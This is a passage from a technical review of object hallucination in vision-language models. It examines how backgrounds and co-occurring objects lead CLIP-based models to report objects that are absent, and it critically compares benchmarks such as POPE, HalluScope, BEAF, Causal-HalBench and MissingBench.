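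Backgrounds explain only part of the drop. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) cut out the animals and showed them to a ViT-L/14 CLIP model on plain grey. The drop shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5 but didn't disappear, so the photographs with less common backgrounds are probably harder in other ways too. The researchers chose the cut-outs that best matched the correct label, which inflates the accuracy, but they did so for both groups of photographs.

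Newer encoders still depend on backgrounds. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) repeats the nine-class test with two encoders, one trained with the CLIP method and one with SigLIP, a later relative that uses a different loss. Both score 89% when the background comes from the same class and 77 to 78% when it comes from a random class. These scores come from a simple classifier trained on each encoder's output for ordinary pictures, where the background helps predict the class. Some of the dependence may therefore come from the classifier learning to use background information that the encoder supplies.

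The effect is larger for actions. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) describes a test on videos in which a person performs one action in front of a background taken from another. From a single frame, CLIP named the background's action in 15% of cases and the person's in 4%. When the background came from a weather forecast, it answered "presenting weather forecast" 89% of the time. One frame often isn't enough to identify a movement, so guessing from the background may have been sensible in many of these cases.

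Detectors that accept a free text description also miss objects depending on where they are placed. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) used an image generator to add objects to pictures of roads, and found that whether the detectors missed an object depended more on its location than on its type.

### Tests of false reports

In a test closer to hallucination, Liu and colleagues paired each image with one correct caption and 27 altered ones. In 21 of these, GPT-4 had inserted one to three absent objects, chosen by the same random, popular and adversarial procedures as in POPE. The other six left out or changed something. Guessing would pick the correct caption for 3.6% of images. The standard ViT-L/14 CLIP model gave it the highest score for only 19.0%, and the best SigLIP model did so for 39.6%.

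The test is strict because a model fails on an image if it prefers even one of the 27 wrong captions to the correct one. If the comparisons were independent, a model that chose correctly in each one 94% of the time would pass on only 19% of images. The overall score also combines results for absent objects that suit the scene with results for random ones, so it shows that an encoder can prefer a caption with an absent object but doesn't show how often the scene is the reason.

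However, *Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?* (2025) found that parsing the captions and scoring them in finer detail raised CLIP's accuracy on this test by up to 39.6%, without any training. The image vector evidently contained information that the plain similarity score did not use.

*From What to How* (2025) measures how well CLIP separates pictures of a class from misleading pictures that share only the class's usual cues. CLIP did this better than ordinary classifiers built on image features, and larger versions of CLIP did better still. CLIP was worse than those classifiers at handling writing in the picture and ambiguous names such as "crane".

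### Subtracting the background from the score

In *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025) correct CLIP's scores without retraining it. They treat the image vector as the sum of an object part, a background part, an interaction between the two and a remainder, so the similarity to a class name splits into the same four terms. The background term can be high for a class that is not in the picture, and they found that pictures with no object still scored for absent classes.

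The method estimates this term and subtracts it:

1. It splits the image vector into contributions from the individual patches.
2. It compares each patch's contribution with every class name. A patch that matches no class well gets a high background weight.
3. Weighted averages of the contributions give one vector for the object and one for the background.
4. For each class, it subtracts a fraction of the background vector's score from the score of the whole image.
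5. It mixes the object vector with many other backgrounds, scores each mixture, subtracts that background's own score and averages the results.
6. It combines the results of steps 4 and 5 and picks the class with the highest total.

The other backgrounds in step 5 can be scene photographs, the backgrounds of other images in the batch, or written descriptions of places. Descriptions work because CLIP puts images and text in the same space.

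In an invented example, a photo of a land bird in front of a lake scores 0.30 for "waterbird" and 0.28 for "landbird". The background vector alone scores 0.12 for "waterbird" and 0.05 for "landbird". Subtracting half of each background score from the matching photo score leaves 0.240 for "waterbird" and 0.255 for "landbird", so the answer changes to "landbird".

On Waterbirds, which shows birds against matching and mismatched backgrounds, the method raised a ViT-L/14 model's average accuracy from 76% to 91–92%, depending on the source of the backgrounds. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 53% to 81–86%. Using random vectors instead of real backgrounds gave much smaller gains or made the results worse. On UrbanCars, which shows cars in unusual settings and alongside unusual objects, a ViT-B/16 model's accuracy with an unusual setting rose from 37% to at most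 48%.

Peng and colleagues reported the best round of their experiments without error bars, so the gains may be somewhat overstated. Baseline accuracy also depends on the set-up. Rubinstein and colleagues measured 84% for the worst combination on Waterbirds with an uncorrected ViT-L/14 CLIP model, about what Peng and colleagues achieved with the correction. Peng and colleagues say the method targets hallucination, but these benchmarks all test whether a model correctly labels an object that is present. They don't test whether subtracting the background would stop a model from reporting a sink in a kitchen without one.

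Another approach changes the encoder itself. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to rate descriptions of 4,096 directions in CLIP's weights by how much they concerned backgrounds or locations, then set the directions with high ratings to zero. This could also remove information that a model needs to identify where a picture was taken.

### What reaches the language model

Most vision-language models take CLIP's separate patch vectors, as *LeVLJEPA* notes, rather than its single image vector or its similarity scores. Peng and colleagues' correction would therefore not carry over directly to these models, and neither would a bias that exists only in the final score. But the encoder mixes information between patches, so the vector for a patch of empty worktop can also reflect the stove beside it.

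The prior could then be counted twice, first when the encoder's output favours a sink because the room is a kitchen, and again when the language model adds its own expectation about kitchens. With the earlier figures, this would raise the probability of a sink from 67% to 89% in the blurred kitchen and from 4% to 14% in the sharp one. Since 14% is still well below half, double counting alone would not make a model report a sink on a clearly empty worktop.

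Retraining the encoder gives a rough idea of how much it contributes to the problem. Liu and colleagues trained CLIP further on 16,000 images with altered captions. For the 336-pixel version, the share of images with the correct caption ranked first rose from 23.3% to 88.8%. When they retrained LLaVA-1.5 with an improved encoder, its score on a hallucination test with unfamiliar kinds of object rose only from 80.2 to 83.2. The encoder therefore contributes to the errors, but some of those that remain may arise because the language model doesn't use evidence that the encoder supplies.

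A language model can learn to rely on the background even when its encoder represents the object well. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) sets up an extreme case for classifiers that use an encoder's features. Every training picture of one kind of bird has the same kind of background, such as snow, and every picture of a similar bird has another, such as grass. Either the bird or the background is then enough to predict the label. Training a language model on ordinary kitchen pictures poses a weaker form of the same problem, since most of them show a sink and the model can often predict it from the rest of the kitchen.

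## Objects that vision-language models report because the scene suggests them

The false sink in the kitchen caption could come from a language prior or from a misreading of the picture. Rohrbach and colleagues tried to tell the two apart by training two extra models on MSCOCO. An image model estimated the probability of each object from the picture alone, and a language model ranked the possible next words from the preceding words alone. The team could then check which model would have made the same mistake as a captioning program. One program, for example, produced "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture without a fork. The language model ranked "fork" first for the last word, while the image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table.

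The team also removed parts of one captioning program in stages. CHAIRi was 7.5% for the full program, 9.5% without the mechanism for focusing on particular regions, and 17.8% once the program no longer received separate features for each region. Versions that hallucinated more tended to make errors that the language model also predicted, while the errors of versions that hallucinated less were closer to the image model's predictions. During training, one version's errors moved away from the language model's predictions and towards the image model's, so it seems to have learned to write fluently before it learned to use the picture.

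This comparison covers a few versions of one program, and its two scores overlap. The language model learned from captions of scenes in which forks lie next to plates, so it learned which objects appear together as well as grammar. The image model was a classifier that could use context, so an error that matches the image model's prediction can still come from a co-occurrence prior.

In a second experiment, which tested learned combinations more directly, Rohrbach and colleagues retrained the programs so that the pairs of objects in the test captions never appeared together in the training captions. The share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 8.4% to 11.3% for one leading program and from 15.4% to 21.3% for the simplest one. This is consistent with the programs completing familiar pairs, although unfamiliar combinations may also be harder to recognise.

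### Yes/no questions about absent companions

POPE's adversarial questions ask about absent companions of the objects in the picture. Li and colleagues published each model's hit rate and its share of "yes" answers. Half of the questions are about present objects, so the share of "yes" is the average of the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and

false-alarm rate = 2 × share of "yes" − hit rate

The table shows results for the two 2023 models that did not answer "yes" to almost every question. The lower rows come from a second version of the test, in which an automatic segmentation tool rather than human annotators determined which objects were present.

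| Model and labels | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, human labels | 16% | 31% | 45% |
| MiniGPT-4, human labels | 27% | 46% | 50% |
| InstructBLIP, automatic labels | 23% | 54% | 71% |
| MiniGPT-4, automatic labels | 17% | 30% | 40% |

False alarms increase from left to right in every row, but much of the increase comes before the last column. With human labels, MiniGPT-4's rate rose by 19 points from random to popular objects and by only 4 more from popular objects to companions. Most of its extra errors could come from a preference for common objects, whatever the scene. With automatic labels, the rise from popular objects to companions was 11 points, so the size of the effect also depends on whether people or software labelled the pictures.

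The same difficulty affects Li and colleagues' analysis of captions. In pictures with a dining table, 56 to 66% of the objects that four models hallucinated were among the ten kinds that most often appear with one. Ten of MSCOCO's 80 kinds picked at random would account for a far smaller share. But the ten most common kinds overall accounted for 42 to 55% of the objects hallucinated across all pictures, and the same kind can be on both lists.

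Khayatan and colleagues largely avoid this problem in their test, HalluScope, by using summed PMI to rank absent objects. They chose MSCOCO pictures whose captions differed as much as possible and built two sets of 3,000, one starting from human labels and the other from a detection program's output. Each picture has four questions. For the baseball scene, three ask whether there is a bat (present), a statue (absent and unrelated) and a baseball cap (an absent companion). The fourth asks which logo appears on the batter's cap. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

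| Model | Present object | Random absent object | Absent companion | Companion taken for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.9 | 89.2 | 58.5 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.3 | 96.6 | 85.3 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.1 | 95.2 | 80.7 | 64.4 |

LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered "yes" for 11% of random objects and 42% of companions. The two Qwen models made far fewer errors, but they also wrongly answered "yes" about four times as often for companions as for random objects. Two other open models, InternVL3.5-8B and Molmo-7B-D, answered between 60% and 73% of the companion questions correctly.

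Khayatan and colleagues take the first two columns as evidence that the models see well enough, and so attribute the errors in the third to learned co-occurrence. But those columns are also easier, partly because the present objects usually appear with the companion, as a bat does with a cap, so the scene helps the model answer correctly. It may also be easier to see that a baseball field has no statue than that none of the players is wearing a cap.

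The labels also favour one of the models. When a detection program gave an uncertain result for an object, the team used Qwen2-VL-7B to check whether it was present, giving the model the relevant part of the picture and a description of the whole. If Qwen2-VL wrongly reported that a companion was present, the object was left off the list of absent ones. This may be why Qwen2-VL did better on companions than the newer Qwen2.5-VL.

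The last column shows a further fall of 16 to 53 points when the question takes the companion for granted. Part of this fall may come from the answer format, because the first three questions allow only "yes" or "no", while the fourth requires the model to contradict the question in its own words. GPT-5-mini judged the answers to the fourth question and counted an answer as correct if it did not imply that the object was there.

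HalluScope has no questions that presuppose a random object, such as "What colour is the statue on the baseball field?" If LLaVA-1.5 also answered that question with a colour, the scene would explain little of its 5.9% result. The drop is good evidence that a misleading question matters, but it doesn't show how much the scene adds once the question has named the object.

### Objects erased from photographs

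In HalluScope's images, the companion object happens to be missing. For one part of ReactBench, Zhou and colleagues instead had an image-editing model erase one of two objects that often appear together, such as the wheels of a skateboard or the mustard on a hot dog. Reviewers compared the edited pictures with the originals and accepted about 40% of all the edits made for the benchmark. The part with erased objects has 1,595 pictures with 12 questions each.

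The 11 open models that answered without writing out their reasoning were right between 29% (LLaVA-v1.6-7B) and 65% (Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct) of the time. The newer Qwen3.5-27B reached only 48%, so newer models are not always better. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised accuracy for five and lowered it for six.

The wording of the question mattered at least as much as the model. Averaged over models, accuracy was 62% on yes/no questions, 50% on multiple-choice questions and 22% on short free-answer questions. Some questions first state what is usual, for instance that people often put mustard on hot dogs, and then ask whether there is any in the image. Zhou and colleagues wrote these statements to mislead the models, but accuracy was highest on these questions, at 69%. The statements may have signalled that something was unusual.

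Other questions offer an absurd alternative, such as whether there is mustard or a bicycle on the bun. Accuracy fell to 32% on these. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct was wrong on 10% of the yes/no questions with a reminder and on 67% of the short-answer questions with an absurd alternative, although both sets used the same pictures with the same objects erased. The questions with an absurd alternative seem to ask for a choice between two things, and mustard is a much better guess than a bicycle, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model would have reported mustard unprompted.

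Zhou and colleagues then asked a language model to assign a cause to each wrong answer that came with written reasoning, about 139,000 answers from 13 models.

| Assigned cause | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A visible object suggests its missing part | A skateboard suggests wheels | 27% |
| An activity suggests a participant or tool | Playing baseball suggests a ball in the glove | 33% |
| The scene or nearby objects suggest another object | An office desk suggests a laptop | 35% |
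| Unclassifiable or other | | 5% |

These shares are weak evidence of how often co-occurrence caused the errors, because the instructions to the labelling model stated that co-occurrence priors had produced each error and asked only which type of prior it was. The labelling model could answer "unclassifiable", but it had no category for errors in which the vision-language model failed to see the edited region, mistook a leftover shadow for the object, or accepted the wording of the question.

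In the laptop example, the question was whether there was an open silver laptop on the right side of the desk, beside the monitor. The model listed the telephone, monitor, desk and printer, and then reported the laptop on the desk. Zhou and colleagues give this as a case of association with the scene, but the question's detailed description of the laptop could also have led the model to report it.

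The shares also vary widely between models given the same pictures. The labelling model attributed 61% of LLaVA-OV-7B's errors to the scene and 6% to missing parts, compared with 22% and 44% for Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking. The two models may have failed on different objects, or they may describe pictures in different styles and so receive different labels. A model's written reasoning also may not reveal what produced its answer, since it can write a plausible justification for a "yes" it would have given anyway.

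### Why long descriptions contain more errors

Objects mentioned later in a description are more likely to be hallucinated. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) divides 1,500 captions by LLaVA-1.5 into single claims. Of the objects mentioned in the first claim, 4.1% were hallucinated, compared with 6.8% in the second, 9.7% in the third and 17.9% from the fourth onwards. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) reports the same tendency and recommends correcting errors in early sentences before they spread.

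One error in a caption can lead to another. Rohrbach and colleagues compared a captioning program with a version that could not write the names of absent objects. After the first hallucinated object, the rest of the sentence differed in 47% of cases, and a hallucinated dog sometimes led to a hallucinated frisbee. However, hallucinated objects came late even in those captions, on average at the sixth word of nine, so an earlier false object can't be the only reason for the pattern.

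Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap*, measured how much LLaVA-1.5-7B depends on the picture as a caption gets longer. At each word, they computed the probabilities of the next word with the picture (P) and without it (Q), keeping the request and the words already written the same. They then compared the two using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), with M = (P + Q)/2

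The sums run over all possible next words. The divergence is zero if the picture makes no difference, and with natural logarithms it can't exceed 0.69. In the invented example where a bare wall lowered the probability of "sink" from 67% to 21%, the divergence is about 0.11.

For LLaVA-1.5, the divergence was high for objects named early and dropped sharply after about the first fifth of the caption. In 100 captions, the hallucination rate was about ten times as high after that point as before it. Two existing methods for strengthening the image's influence kept the divergence somewhat higher but did not stop it from falling.

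Liu and colleagues conclude that the model increasingly relies on language priors. That may be right, but a low divergence can also have a harmless cause, because the words already written contain information from the picture. Once a caption has mentioned a kitchen, a stove and an oven, a model can infer much of what the picture shows without having it as input. Removing the picture then changes the prediction less, even if the model used the picture well when writing those words.

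In their second and more informative experiment, they asked the model to name any element of the picture in one word or phrase, and looked up the probability of each object from its earlier caption. Real objects had a higher probability than hallucinated ones in 85% of comparisons, compared with 69% when they used the probabilities from the point where the caption named each object. The model could therefore separate real objects from hallucinated ones better without its own earlier text in the context. Some of this advantage may arise because a request for one word or phrase favours large, central objects, which are less likely to be hallucinated.

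In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested whether length itself causes hallucinations. They used 500 MSCOCO images and three small models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4. In one condition, they cropped each image to a central square with about a third of the original area. In another, they added two sentences describing the image to the prompt and asked for other details. Hallucinated objects appeared earlier in the response in both conditions.

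Both changes leave the model with fewer real objects to report. If a model keeps writing after it has named everything it clearly recognises, it must turn to objects it is less sure of, and the scene can suggest likely ones. If this explanation is right, a long description of a crowded street could contain fewer hallucinated objects than an equally long description of an almost empty room. The explanation would also account for why a length limit reduces hallucinations without making the model better at judging what is in the picture.

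Zheng and colleagues also gave each model five different requests about the same picture. Objects that appeared in only one of the five responses made up about 30% of the hallucinations, so most appeared in at least two. Something in the picture evidently leads models to report particular objects that aren't there. The cause could be the scene, but an ambiguous shape would produce the same repetition.

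Newer models make fewer of these errors in long descriptions. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, asked several models to describe 500 MSCOCO pictures in detail. When each model always picked the most probable next word, 52% of LLaVA-1.5's captions mentioned at least one absent object, compared with 32% of InternVL3.5's and 25% of Qwen3-VL's.

### Attention to the picture

When the scene and the preceding words lead a model to name an object that isn't in the image, the model may draw less on the image than when it names one that is. Researchers have looked for this difference in the attention weights, which set how strongly each word position draws on every earlier position, including the image patches. Earlier studies reported that models attend more to the image when naming real objects than when naming hallucinated ones, and some methods use this to detect hallucinations.

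Zohrabi and colleagues found the same difference in LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of 5,000 pictures, but only when they averaged over whole captions. When they compared words at the same position, hallucinated objects received as much attention to the image as real ones, or more, at most positions. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference between two groups reverses once each is divided into comparable parts. With A for attention, y for whether the object is real and t for its position in the caption,

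E[A | y] = Σ p(t | y) · E[A | y, t]

The average attention for each kind of object depends on where in the caption that kind tends to occur. In the following invented example, hallucinated objects receive more attention than real ones both early and late in the caption, but their overall average is lower because most of them occur late, when attention is lower.

| | Attention early | Attention late | Share that occur early | Average attention |
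|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 0.30 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Hallucinated objects | 0.32 | 0.12 | 20% | 0.16 |

Repetition distorts the comparison in the other direction. A model attends more to the image when it first mentions an object than when it mentions it again, and captions repeat real objects more often than hallucinated ones. So at any given position in a caption, more of the real objects are repeats, which lowers the average attention to the image for real objects. When Zohrabi and colleagues separated first mentions from repeats, the gap in attention between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared.

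Low average attention is poor evidence that a co-occurrence prior caused an error. Equal attention doesn't rule out a prior, because a model can attend to a stove and infer a sink from it. Zohrabi and colleagues' average hides which patches matter because it combines all attention heads (the separate attention units in each layer), layers 5 to 18 and the 20 most attended patches. Their hallucination detector benefited from the values of individual heads, but removing position and repetition from its inputs hurt its performance more.

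### Other explanations for the same pattern

Missing labels can create a similar pattern even if a model makes no errors. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that most label errors in Pascal VOC, another collection of photographs, were unmarked objects, many of them small. Such omissions raise the false-alarm rate far more for companions than for random objects. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 kitchen pictures show a sink and that annotators overlook 5% of the sinks. They would then label 240 pictures as having no sink, although 40 of these show one. A model that identified every sink correctly would get a false-alarm rate of 17%. If only 10 of 1,000 street pictures show a sink, the same rate of omission would produce a false-alarm rate of about 0.05%.

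Label errors seem to affect false alarms on POPE less than the example might suggest. *RePOPE* (2025), which corrects the labels of POPE's MSCOCO pictures, found many more errors among questions labeled "yes" than among those labeled "no", and false alarms depend only on the "no" questions. However, the corrections changed the ranking of models by F1 score, which combines recall with the share of "yes" answers that are right, so small differences on POPE are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

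Frequency, missing labels and leading questions can each explain only part of the evidence. HalluScope's ranking does not favour common objects, its labels went through additional checks, and its random and companion questions use the same wording. The fourfold difference in false alarms between the two kinds of question is therefore the best evidence here that small open models report objects because of what surrounds them. However, companions may on average be smaller than random objects or look more like something in the picture, which could explain some of the difference.

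If a model reports a sink in a picture of a kitchen that has a stove and a shiny metal tray but no sink, the stove may have suggested one, or the model may have mistaken the tray for one. Counting errors over thousands of unedited pictures won't separate these causes, because stoves and trays both occur mostly in kitchens and so will both be linked to false sinks. ReactBench's edits don't separate them either, because they remove the object in question and leave everything that might suggest it. To test whether the stove is responsible, a researcher has to erase the stove, leave the tray in place and ask about the sink again.

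## Tests with edited scenes and what each edit shows

Erasing the stove from a kitchen picture changes the prior for a sink in the log-odds identity, while erasing the sink itself changes the likelihood ratio. The table lists which terms each of four kinds of edit changes.

| Edit | Example | Evidence about the object in question | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the expected object | Erase the sink, ask about the sink | Now against it | Unchanged |
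| Replace a companion | Turn the stove into a surfboard, ask about the sink | Unchanged | Weaker |
| Insert an unexpected object | Put a sink on a beach, ask about the sink | Now in favour of it | Low |
| Alter a detail | Give a chicken a third leg, ask for the number of legs | Now favours an unusual answer | Comes mainly from the chicken itself |

### Removing the expected object

*BEAF* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2024) erased one kind of object at a time from 500 MSCOCO photographs, producing 1,727 edited pictures. One program outlined the objects, and another filled the holes with generated content that suited the surroundings, a process called inpainting. Annotators then sorted the results and cleaned up shadows and leftover fragments by hand.

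The team asked the same yes/no questions about each picture before and after the edit. If an editor erases an apple from a picture and a researcher asks whether there is an apple, a model can give four pairs of answers:

| Before the edit | After the edit | Name in BEAF |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True understanding |
| Yes | Yes | Stubbornness (positive) |
| No | No | Stubbornness (negative) |
| No | Yes | Ignorance |

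A fifth score, indecision, covers questions about objects that the editor didn't change, such as a cup beside the apple. It is the share of these questions that the model answered correctly for only one of the two versions of the picture. The table shows the results for small open models, in percent.

| Model | True understanding | "Yes" both times | "No" both times | Indecision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
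| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32.6 | 61.3 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 24.3 | 72.0 | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 33.5 | 51.3 | 14.6 | 5.2 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 11.1 | 84.4 | 4.2 | 6.1 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 24.6 | 72.1 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Shikra-7B | 52.7 | 31.2 | 15.7 | 5.7 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 79.7% of all BEAF questions correctly but detected only a third of the removals. The two figures are compatible because each edited picture comes with about 12 questions, most of them about objects that were not removed.

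True understanding minus ignorance equals the hit rate on the originals minus the false-alarm rate on the edits. Ignorance was below 1% for every model, so true understanding nearly equals that difference. Models that differ in how readily they answer "yes" can therefore get similar true-understanding scores. LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B have almost the same score, but LLaVA reported 61% of the erased objects as present and missed 6% of the objects in the originals, while InstructBLIP reported 52% and missed 15%.

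A model may answer "yes" both before and after the object is erased because of the rest of the scene, but a model that answers "yes" to everything gives the same two answers. Moon and colleagues found the most errors for objects such as traffic lights, vases and remote controls, so the models may also have failed to resolve small objects.

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same edit to filter images. If a model still detects an object after it has been removed, the original image is poor evidence of how the model locates that object.

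BEAF's pictures can also be used for the stove test, because the team erased each object in turn and repeated the questions about the others. In one scene, erasing a vase or a book corrected most of Shikra's wrong answers about other objects. But the indecision score counts such corrections as faults, so a model that stopped reporting a sink that wasn't there after the stove was erased would score worse than one that kept reporting it.

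### Replacing a companion

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-HalBench*, replaced an object in a scene with one that rarely appears with the scene's other objects. Their causal model of the problem has four variables: the image X, the question Q, the answer Y and the co-occurrence bias C, which stands for the combinations of objects in the training data. Arrows run from X and Q to Y, because the answer should depend on both. Arrows also run from C to X, because images contain these combinations, and from C to Y, because the model being tested has learned them. A second path, X ← C → Y, therefore connects the image and the answer.

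An editor breaks the arrow from C to X by choosing the picture's content, written do(X = x′) for an edited picture x′. The effect of the edit is

E[Y | do(X = x′), Q] − E[Y | X, Q]

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the effect is a difference in accuracy. The arrow from C to Y remains, because the model keeps what it has learned. The difference therefore measures how much one visible object influences the answers about others, which is only part of the prior.

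To make each edit, the team picked two objects that appear together in an MSCOCO picture and replaced one of them. They used Gemini to select the replacement from the objects that least often occur with the remaining one, and an inpainting program to insert it. After discarding poor results by hand, they had 1,387 edited versions of 757 pictures.

Suppose the editor turns a skier into a bear. The team would ask three kinds of question:

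- Are there skis? The skis are in both versions, and the fall in accuracy after the edit shows how much the skier helped the model recognise them.
- Is there a backpack? Backpacks often appear with people, but neither version contains one. The rise in accuracy shows how many false reports depended on the skier.
- Is there a bear? The share of "no" answers shows how often the model missed the new object.

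The next table converts the published accuracies into error rates for seven of the nine models, in percent.

| Model | Absent objects reported, before → after | Companions missed, before → after | New objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 24.8 → 14.6 | 9.0 → 14.4 | 7.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 27.6 → 20.5 | 11.1 → 13.9 | 29.3 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 21.9 → 19.1 | 10.2 → 13.4 | 14.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 18.9 → 17.8 | 9.1 → 13.6 | 6.8 |
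| GPT-4o | 9.0 → 7.5 | 20.9 → 24.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.6 → 12.3 | 18.1 → 26.2 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.4 → 1.9 | 30.0 → 31.8 | 27.3 |

The false reports are the most relevant result, because the reported object is absent from both versions of the scene and only its usual companion changes. Replacing that companion removed two-fifths of Kimi-VL's false reports and a quarter of InternVL2.5's. For six of the nine models, the false-report rate fell by less than two percentage points.

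A small fall does not show that a model has a weak prior. If the editor replaces only the skier, the snow, the skis and the other people remain, and they may be enough to make the model report a backpack. Qwen2.5-VL also made few false reports before the edit, so the number could not fall far. A large fall could have a cause other than the prior if the replaced object looked like the absent one. For example, a model that mistakes a bench for a chair will stop reporting the chair when the bench is gone.

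The rise in missed companions is harder to interpret because the inpainting program edited an area somewhat larger than the replaced object, and may have damaged the skis next to the skier. Xu and colleagues list damage to neighbouring objects as a possible side effect of their edits.

### Inserting an unexpected object

Each replacement also inserts an object that doesn't belong, as Rosenfeld and colleagues did when they pasted an elephant into a living room. A model that relies heavily on the scene should miss such objects more often than objects that fit. Xu and colleagues take a high rate of missed insertions as a sign of this reliance, and suggest that newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL may depend more on co-occurrence than older ones.

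Their figures give little support for that suggestion. Qwen2.5-VL missed 27.3% of the inserted objects, but also 30.0% of the ordinary companions in the unedited pictures. It seems to answer "yes" only when the evidence is strong, whatever the object. Six of the nine models missed inserted objects less often than ordinary ones. Only InternVL2.5 clearly shows the expected pattern, missing 29.3% of inserted objects and 11.1% of ordinary ones. The comparison is rough because a generated object may be larger or clearer than a real one in the background.

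Inserting an object mainly tests for misses. To test for hallucinations, a researcher could insert a stove into a picture of a garage and ask whether there is a sink. Xu and colleagues asked about absent objects that usually appear with the object they had removed, rather than with the one they had inserted.

### Removing an essential part

Of these tests, *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used the newest models. It contains 452 edited images, each missing one part that the object needs in order to work, such as the handlebar of a bicycle, the spout of a kettle or the vertical stabiliser of an aircraft. The edits cover 387 part names and start from 175 photographs, many of which the team used several times, erasing a different part each time. The team made 64% of the edits with the image generator Nano Banana 2 and the rest with a manual eraser.

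Nine models released in 2026 received one picture at a time and had to state whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. Three annotators answered the same question without knowing which pictures the team had edited. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the original pictures and the percentage of "not visible" answers on the edited ones. The last three columns come from an experiment in which the models also received a detector's report.

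| Model | Originals | Edits | Edits, report first | Edits, report afterwards | Errors that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1 | 70.1 | 74.8 | 76.3 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 96.5 | 60.4 | 63.5 | 76.3 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5 | 54.2 | 55.3 | 61.5 | 84.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 94.2 | 50.0 | 60.6 | 63.7 | 68.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8 | 46.9 | 52.4 | 62.6 | 67.9 |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 97.8 | 46.2 | 56.9 | 61.9 | 70.5 |
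| Kimi K2.5 | 96.5 | 45.1 | 55.5 | 75.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99.1 | 42.7 | 52.9 | 59.7 | 70.5 |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 96.2 | 39.6 | 47.1 | 57.7 | 73.7 |
| Annotators | 100.0 | 97.6 | | | |

When the models were wrong about an edit, they called the part "clearly visible" more often than "hard to see". MiMo v2.6 Pro did so on 57% of the edits and chose "hard to see" on 3%. All nine models failed on 73 edits, and all nine succeeded on 72. In a second run, some answers changed, but no model's rate moved by more than four points.

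The annotators' score matters because the expectation of a handlebar is so strong that only very clear evidence should outweigh it, and people evidently found the evidence clear enough. Their score may be slightly too high because the team redid an edit if two of the three annotators thought they saw the missing part. But only 21 of the 452 items needed another edit for any reason, so this can explain little of the gap. Each annotator also saw both versions of every picture, in shuffled order, and may sometimes have remembered the original.

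The high scores on the originals rule out a general reluctance to answer "visible". Luo and colleagues also take them as proof that the models recognise the parts, but a model that answered only from expectation, for example that bicycles have handlebars, would also be right about every original. The pairs therefore don't show whether a model fails to detect that a part is missing or detects this and answers from expectation anyway. Luo and colleagues also examined this question by training probes on a small open model.

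The errors also occur when the question doesn't name the missing part. The team asked five of the models to list every part they could see, and checked whether the missing part was on the list. Since models also leave out parts that are present, the team subtracted the rate of such omissions on the originals from the success rates. The corrected rates ran from 40% to 67%, and the five models ranked in the same order as on the question that named the part.

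### A detector's report, and real detectors

The experiment with the report used a fixed text stating that an external detector had not found the part and giving a detection confidence of 0.03. In some requests, this report came before the question. In others, the model first answered without it, then received its own answer, the report, and an instruction to reconsider.

The report raised the success rate of every model. The average rose from 51% to 58% when the report came first and to 66% when it came afterwards. The second version also prompts the model to think again, so the larger gain may not come from the order alone. Even then, 44% to 85% of the errors remained, depending on the model.

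It is hard to tell how much a model should have trusted the report, because the team supplied it only with edited pictures, where it was always true. A model that believed any detector would therefore have looked better here. Real detectors were poor at this task. Luo and colleagues ran three detectors that accept free text and measured how well their confidence scores separated originals from edits. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen original scores higher than a randomly chosen edit. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

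| Detector | AUROC | Part reported on originals | Part reported on edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 | 0.64 | 85.8% | 74.1% |
| YOLOE | 0.59 | 16.6% | 9.5% |
| Grounding DINO | 0.49 | 90.0% | 89.2% |

OWLv2 failed to find the part in 25.9% of the edited images and 14.2% of the originals, so a "not detected" report is only 1.8 times as likely when the part is missing as when it is present. Such a report deserves little weight, so the remaining errors are weak evidence that models fail to use good evidence in text. However, the models still had the image, which was enough for people to answer correctly.

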